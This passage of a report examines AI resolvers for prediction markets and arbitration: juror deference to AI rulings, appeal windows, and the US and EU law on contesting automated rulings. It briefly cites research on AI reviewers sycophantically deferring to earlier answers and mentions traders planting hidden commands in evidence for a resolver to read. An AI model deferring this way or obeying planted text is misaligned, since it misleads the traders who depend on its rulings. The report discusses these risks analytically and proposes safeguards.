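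Jurors can also have a financial reason to defer to the AI. Like UMA, Schuh's system fines jurors who vote against the final ruling and shares the money among those who voted with it. A published AI ruling gives jurors an obvious answer to agree on.

Suppose a juror on a three-person panel believes the AI is wrong but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that each of the other two will uphold its ruling. In Schuh's example, a juror in the minority loses 200 units of collateral. If the units are USDC and the majority splits them equally, the juror loses about 53 USDC on average by voting against the AI and gains about 29 by upholding its ruling. Schuh's system pays the jurors in every round according to the final ruling, so a later appeal could reverse these results, but the juror can't count on anyone appealing.

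The AI and its reviewers may also share a bias. The American Arbitration Association's system learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. A commentary in Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) warns that these awards contain the biases and prevailing habits of the people who wrote them. An experienced construction arbitrator may have the same habits, and so could approve a biased draft even without deferring to the AI.

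AI reviewers can also defer to others instead of reasoning independently. Kota cites research that found this behavior, called sycophancy, in 58 percent of cases across several leading models. Once it began, it persisted 78.5 percent of the time. GenLayer's new validators start by reviewing the existing result, so they may be more likely to approve it than if they had worked out their own answer first.

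Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's ruling would reduce this risk. Kalshi already has a second employee determine each outcome independently. An arbitrator, however, would have to decide the whole case without the AI's draft, which would eliminate most of the savings. An institution could withhold the draft until the arbitrator has decided in a random sample of cases, then compare the results with those of arbitrators who saw the draft first.

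It could also test reviewers on old cases, giving them some AI drafts that are correct and some that contain a deliberate error. If an arbitrator misses eight of 20 serious errors, the parties should know that before they rely on human review. Market jurors could take the same test, with invented markets and evidence, before they hear real appeals.

### When should the money go out?

An appeal can't help much after a contract has paid the wrong traders, because blockchain payments are normally irreversible. According to GenLayer's *Finality*, nobody can appeal or alter a result after its appeal window closes. If an appeal succeeds before then, the network may have to recalculate later transactions that relied on the overturned result.

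GenLayer also sells "fast finality", in which a user pays to have every validator rule immediately and skips the usual appeal window. The losing party then can't appeal to a larger panel, because no validators are left to add, and there is no time for anyone to find new evidence. The documentation suggests it for emergencies. A prediction market should probably disable it, because the winning side would gain the most from ending the case early.

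The false map of Myrnohrad shows why the length of the window matters. The Institute for the Study of War acknowledged the unauthorized edit one or two days after it happened. A 30-minute window or Polymarket's two-hour window could easily have closed while the map was still wrong. With Schuh's 72 hours, a losing trader could probably have cited the institute's own statement.

Delaying a payout to allow an appeal costs little compared with a wrong payout. If traders could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, holding $1 million for three days costs them about $411 in interest. The delay is worthwhile if it prevents a wrong payout in more than about one in 2,400 such markets. The cost is higher for people who want to bet the money again the same evening, but it would have to be many times higher to justify a 30-minute limit on a large market.

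For small sums, people may reasonably prefer a quick answer. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AI in Arbitration*, the Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales) says that about 60 million eBay disputes a year get a final decision within 24 hours. He doubts that people make those decisions, and says parties to an arbitration could also agree to let a machine decide.

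A platform could therefore set the window according to the money at stake, with perhaps two hours for a market worth a few hundred dollars and three days for one worth $1 million. It could also keep trading open during the window, as Polymarket does during a dispute. A winner who didn't want to wait could then sell a $1 share for 99 cents to someone willing to wait, and the original money would stay in the contract until the window closed.

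## What recourse does the law give against an automated ruling?

A trader who has lost an appeal, or missed the deadline for one, can still turn to a regulator or a court. Neither is likely to reconsider whether the event happened. Under US law, they mainly examine whether the exchange followed its own rules, and whether whoever gave the ruling was honest and did the job the parties had agreed on. European law may add a right to a human review and an explanation, but whether that right covers market resolution is unsettled. No court appears to have decided whether an AI's ruling on a prediction market binds the traders.

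### What must a US exchange do?

An exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and meet the core principles in the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment from March, lists the principles relevant to settlement. The exchange must enforce the terms of its contracts, prevent disruptions of the settlement process and list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

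An exchange can list a new contract without the agency's prior approval by certifying that it complies with the law and waiting one business day. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, up from 131 in 2021.

In March 2026, CFTC staff asked exchanges to name the data sources for settlement in these filings and assess their "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance", according to a passage quoted by the news site InGame. The law firm Willkie notes that the staff also flagged sports contracts whose outcome depends on one person or a small group.

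An AI resolver that read baseball scores from a league's feed could easily meet these expectations. One that read whatever a search engine returned would have more trouble, because the exchange can't name those pages in advance. The exchange could restrict the model to a fixed list of sources, but it would still have to assess each one, since even a named source can be falsified, as the map of Myrnohrad was.

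Handing the work to an AI company probably wouldn't relieve the exchange of these duties. CFTC rules let exchanges hire certain outside bodies for regulatory work but require them to keep authority over the substantive decisions. This requirement may limit what an exchange can leave to a model, but that seems untested.

Kalshi's rulebook provides for a committee to review doubtful outcomes. According to *Prediction Markets* (2026), a letter to the CFTC from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, such committees consist of members of the exchange's board, most of them independent directors. The committee is still part of the company whose contract is in dispute. The firm suggests that the CFTC encourage panels with experts in subjects such as sports or economics, whose decisions would bind all traders. It also wants exchanges to publish these decisions, which would help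 a losing trader show that an exchange had treated two similar cases differently.

The same letter proposes an explicit ban on inducing people to help a trader's bet if they control the outcome or work for a source that decides it. This would cover bribing a mapmaker. For an AI resolver, the ban would also have to cover planting text for the model to read, since a trader can do that without inducing anyone.

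### Who "performed" at the Super Bowl?

The dispute over whether Cardi B performed shows that a complaint to the regulator may achieve little. Adams (2026), a lawyer at Steptoe, puts trading at more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket in *It's Not On The House*. Kalshi's rules said that "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" did not count as performing. Cardi B danced and mouthed the words but had no microphone.

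This looks like a strong case for No, but Kalshi based its 74–26 split between No and Yes on a clause that gives it sole discretion when the rules don't resolve an ambiguity.

The trader who complained to the CFTC had bet on Yes and argued that this settlement violated the Commodity Exchange Act. The roughly $3,700 claimed would match 5,000 contracts that each paid 74 cents less than a winning Yes. In response to the dispute, the CFTC stressed that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which the agency doesn't write or dictate. It does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

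People who had bet on No could have complained too, since they received 74 cents instead of the full payout under rules that seemed to favor them. An AI resolver might have awarded either side the full payout, but the exchange could have replaced that ruling with the same split payout as long as it kept its discretion clause.

Traders can also sue an exchange under the Commodity Exchange Act for failing to enforce its rules. They have to prove that the exchange acted in bad faith and that this caused their loss. A model's misreading of a rule would not by itself show bad faith. The case would be stronger if the exchange had test results showing that its model misread a certain type of contract but kept using the model for that type.

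### The 2026 rules leave resolution alone

The CFTC has written several rules for prediction markets this year, mostly about which contracts exchanges may offer and who regulates them:

| Subject | Latest step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts contrary to the public interest | Approved December 4 | Takes effect in 60 days |
| Event contracts as swaps, a type of derivative | Proposed October 9 | Comments closed November 18 |
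| Reporting of trading data | Final rule November 23 | Takes effect in stages |
| Marketing and customer funds | Proposed December 3 | Open for comment for 60 days |

The first rule concerns contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The CFTC proposed it in June as *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which has no section on AI or outside resolvers. One of its factors is whether a market has the capacity to administer its contracts, which could matter if an exchange relied on a model it couldn't supervise.

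The other measures are less relevant here. The swap definition, described in Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026), is meant to settle the CFTC's jurisdiction. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a rule on the reports that exchanges and brokers file. The latest proposal is about deceptive advertising and keeping customers' money separate, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026).

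The CFTC's March notice invited comments on what procedures exchanges should have for disputes over whether an event occurred, and whether credit default swaps offer a useful precedent. Its questions about exchanges' duties also cover blockchain-based markets, but they don't mention AI. KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) says that later rules may address the core principles and blockchain-based markets. Until then, an AI resolver on a US exchange falls under the general principles.

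The argument over jurisdiction also affects recourse. States consider many of these contracts gambling, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that Nevada can regulate sports betting on the platforms. Kalshi's general counsel argues that the December rule undercuts the states' position, and the Supreme Court may take up the issue. In Nevada, a sportsbook customer can ask the state gaming regulator to investigate a refused payout and decide whether the bookmaker owes the money. If the states win, some traders might get a review of the ruling itself, which the CFTC did not offer in the Cardi B dispute.

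### The suit against Polymarket

*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth can be manipulated. No ruling in the case appears to have been published.

Evidence that UMA's voters are often linked to Polymarket accounts, and sometimes have a stake in the result, supports a general claim of conflict of interest. To win damages, a plaintiff will probably have to show more, such as that conflicted votes decided a particular ruling and that the ruling caused a loss. Polymarket will probably reply that its users agreed to a token vote. The case may then depend on what the company told users about the voters.

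If an AI had given the ruling, evidence of a defect could be easier to get. A plaintiff could rerun an open model on the saved articles or test it on similar cases, whereas nobody can rerun a token vote. The plaintiff would still have to show that the defect broke a promise or a law.

### What can the terms of use rule out?

A platform's terms may state that an outside resolver decides the outcome, that its answer is final and that the platform isn't liable for mistakes. A trader who accepted these terms can't easily claim that the platform promised a correct answer. The terms protect the platform less if it wrote the criteria, issued a clarification or could have overruled the resolver, because the trader can then challenge the platform's own conduct.

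Adams recommends that operators require individual arbitration and make users waive class actions. These clauses matter most for small losses, because few traders would bring a separate case over $50. Adams warns that the clauses bind only users who have properly agreed to them, for example by ticking a box beside clearly visible terms.

Courts also limit how a company can use its discretion. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a student's score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose by 410 points, and the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the test for him. Its terms allowed it to cancel doubtful scores but also let students submit evidence. New York's highest court found that the company had not considered his evidence in good faith and ordered it to do so, but did not order it to release the score.

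If a platform promised to consider traders' evidence but never gave it to the AI model resolving the dispute, a court could order a new ruling without deciding the outcome itself. New York courts refuse to enforce disclaimers that would excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Running a resolver without ever testing it for prompt injection might qualify as gross negligence, but a single error by a well-tested system probably wouldn't.

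Consumers in the European Union have stronger protection. A 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists examples that courts may strike out, including terms that give a business the exclusive right to interpret the contract. A platform that used a discretion clause like Kalshi's against European consumers could face this objection. The objection is weaker when an independent resolver interprets the contract.

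### Decisions the parties left to someone else

Companies have long let a third party settle a particular question, such as the value of a business or the quality of a cargo. English courts call this expert determination and generally uphold the answer even if it is wrong. They set it aside for fraud or bias, or if the expert materially departed from the instructions. A contract can also allow challenges for obvious errors.

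In *Veba Oil v. Petrotrade*, an English appeal from 2001, the court held that a test result did not bind the parties because the inspectors had departed from their instructions. The contract, for gasoil, named the laboratory method for measuring the fuel's density, but the inspectors used a newer and more accurate one.

The parallel with AI is close. If a market's rules name one model and the operator runs its more accurate successor, a losing trader could argue that the ruling has no effect, and the successor's accuracy would not defeat that argument. By the same logic, a ruling from the promised model, with the promised prompt and evidence, would be hard to overturn merely because it was wrong. Records and proofs that identify the model therefore have a legal use, though a court applying American law might reason differently.

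Delaware, whose law governs many American business contracts, distinguishes experts from arbitrators. An expert normally decides a limited factual question, while an arbitrator can decide a whole legal claim. If a court classed an AI resolver as an expert, the court might accept the resolver's finding on whether Cardi B sang but decide for itself what "perform" meant. Clear contract terms could give the resolver authority over both questions.

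A court might also treat a model as a formula in the contract, like a price index, rather than as an expert. It would then ask only whether the parties ran the agreed procedure. That would make rulings harder to overturn, but it would be harsh on traders if someone had fed the model a false article. No case appears to have settled whether a model should be treated as an expert or a formula.

### When will a court set aside an award?

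If a platform's terms send disputes to arbitration, the Federal Arbitration Act gives the loser four main grounds for asking a court to set aside the award. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that parties can't add to them by contract. Applied to an AI's award, they might work like this:

| Ground in the Act | Possible example with an AI |
|---|---|
| A party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means | The winner planted a hidden command in the evidence |
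| The arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt | The operator secretly bet on the outcome |
| The arbitrator refused to hear important evidence, or otherwise treated a party unfairly | The software discarded one side's documents |
| The arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted | The system ruled on a claim nobody had submitted |

A simple mistake is not one of the listed grounds for overturning an arbitration award. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes an award of legal fees that covered work on counterclaims, even though the parties had agreed to pay their own lawyers for that work. The court accepted that the error had determined the result on that issue, but it upheld the award because the fact the arbitrator missed was not obvious enough to meet the second part of the court's test.

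Arbitrators don't have to give reasons unless the parties require it. A court could therefore uphold an AI's award even if it came with no explanation, or with one that misstated a fact. It is unsettled whether the Federal Arbitration Act, which dates from 1925 and was written with human arbitrators in mind, covers a decision by software alone. In the American Arbitration Association's AI system, a human arbitrator approves each award, which largely avoids the question.

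### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first prominent case about an arbitrator's use of AI ended without settling whether that use is grounds for setting aside an award. John LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam game store. In April 2025, he asked a federal court in California to set aside the award (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). He argued that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, according to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an account by SVAMC, an arbitration center in Silicon Valley.

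The petition relied on circumstantial evidence. The arbitrator had issued a 29-page award over the winter holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. He had mentioned that he had used ChatGPT for writing in the past and that he wanted to finish before a trip. The petition also claimed that the award contained facts neither side had put in the record, including statements about the gaming company Roblox and competition in the Chinese market.

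LaPaglia's lawyers also had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph on Roblox. According to the petition, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, ChatGPT replied that the awkward and repetitive wording suggested an AI. This is poor evidence, because people write awkwardly too and a chatbot can't reliably identify an author from a paragraph. The claim about outside facts was much stronger, because relying on facts that the parties never had a chance to answer could be unfair whether the arbitrator got them from ChatGPT or his own memory.

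The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI improperly. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that the case raised no question of federal law and that the amount in dispute was below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear certain disputes under state law.

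Many traders would face the same obstacle. The Cardi B complaint was for about a twentieth of the $75,000 minimum, so a similar challenge to an arbitral award would usually belong in state court.

Even a victory for LaPaglia would have helped such traders only a little. He complained that an AI had decided his case when he had agreed to a human arbitrator, but traders on a platform like Delphi agree to an AI judge from the start. Their best comparable complaint would be that the operator had used a different model from the one they agreed to, or that an employee had changed the answer.

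### Is an AI resolver high-risk under EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. They also include AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". An explanatory recital adds that this last category applies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

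The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Providers will then have to manage risks, keep logs, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. They will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

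It is unsettled whether market resolution counts as alternative dispute resolution. The Act doesn't mention prediction markets. An AI resolver applies rules to facts and determines who is owed money, much as an arbitrator does. But most markets resolve before anyone has objected, so a court might see resolution as carrying out a contract, as when a price feed settles a currency trade.

The category most likely begins at the first dispute. An AI that proposes an answer on an undisputed market would then fall outside it, while one that decides an appeal between traders would probably fall inside. GenLayer's panels would be closer to the definition than UMA's bot. Even the appeal stage might not qualify, because token holders and validators don't much resemble a traditional arbitration body, and the rules they apply are a market's criteria, which may not count as law.

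The Act also exempts some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work and don't materially influence the decision. An AI that sorts evidence by date might qualify. There is a reasonable argument that Kalshi's Harrison, which checks outcomes that employees have already determined, also qualifies, but the argument is weaker if employees change their answers to match Harrison's.

A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Traders could argue that a ruling harms their right to property, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

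### Does data-protection law give a right to a human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, present their view and contest the decision.

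The EU's Court of Justice has read "decision" broadly. In December 2023, it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. A platform might therefore be subject to the rule even if an employee approves whatever the AI recommends.

The difficulty is that a market's ruling is usually about an event. A model that decides whether a central bank cut interest rates gives the same answer for every trader without evaluating any of them, whereas SCHUFA's score used data about the loan applicant. A trader could reply that the ruling automatically determines the payout to a particular account, and that losing $50,000 is a significant effect. The argument that the ruling is about an event seems stronger for an ordinary market, but the question is unsettled.

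Article 22 fits individual contracts better. If an AI decides whether a named freelancer's work was good enough to earn 2,000 USDC, it uses that person's data to decide what they are owed, so the freelancer would have a strong claim to human review. A market about a named person is an odd case, because the model processes that person's data but the money belongs to others. A ruling on whether Zelensky wore a suit, for example, used photographs of him but had no legal effect on him.

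Where the rule applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian case in which a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

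This right would cover the operator's procedure, including the model's inputs and how the model used them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's written reasoning shows what caused the ruling.

Contesting a decision also requires someone with the power to change it. On a blockchain, the operator may be unable to reverse a payment, and it may be unclear which company is responsible for the data. To respect the right to contest, a platform would have to offer human review before the contract paid out, or set aside enough money to compensate traders who later won their challenges.
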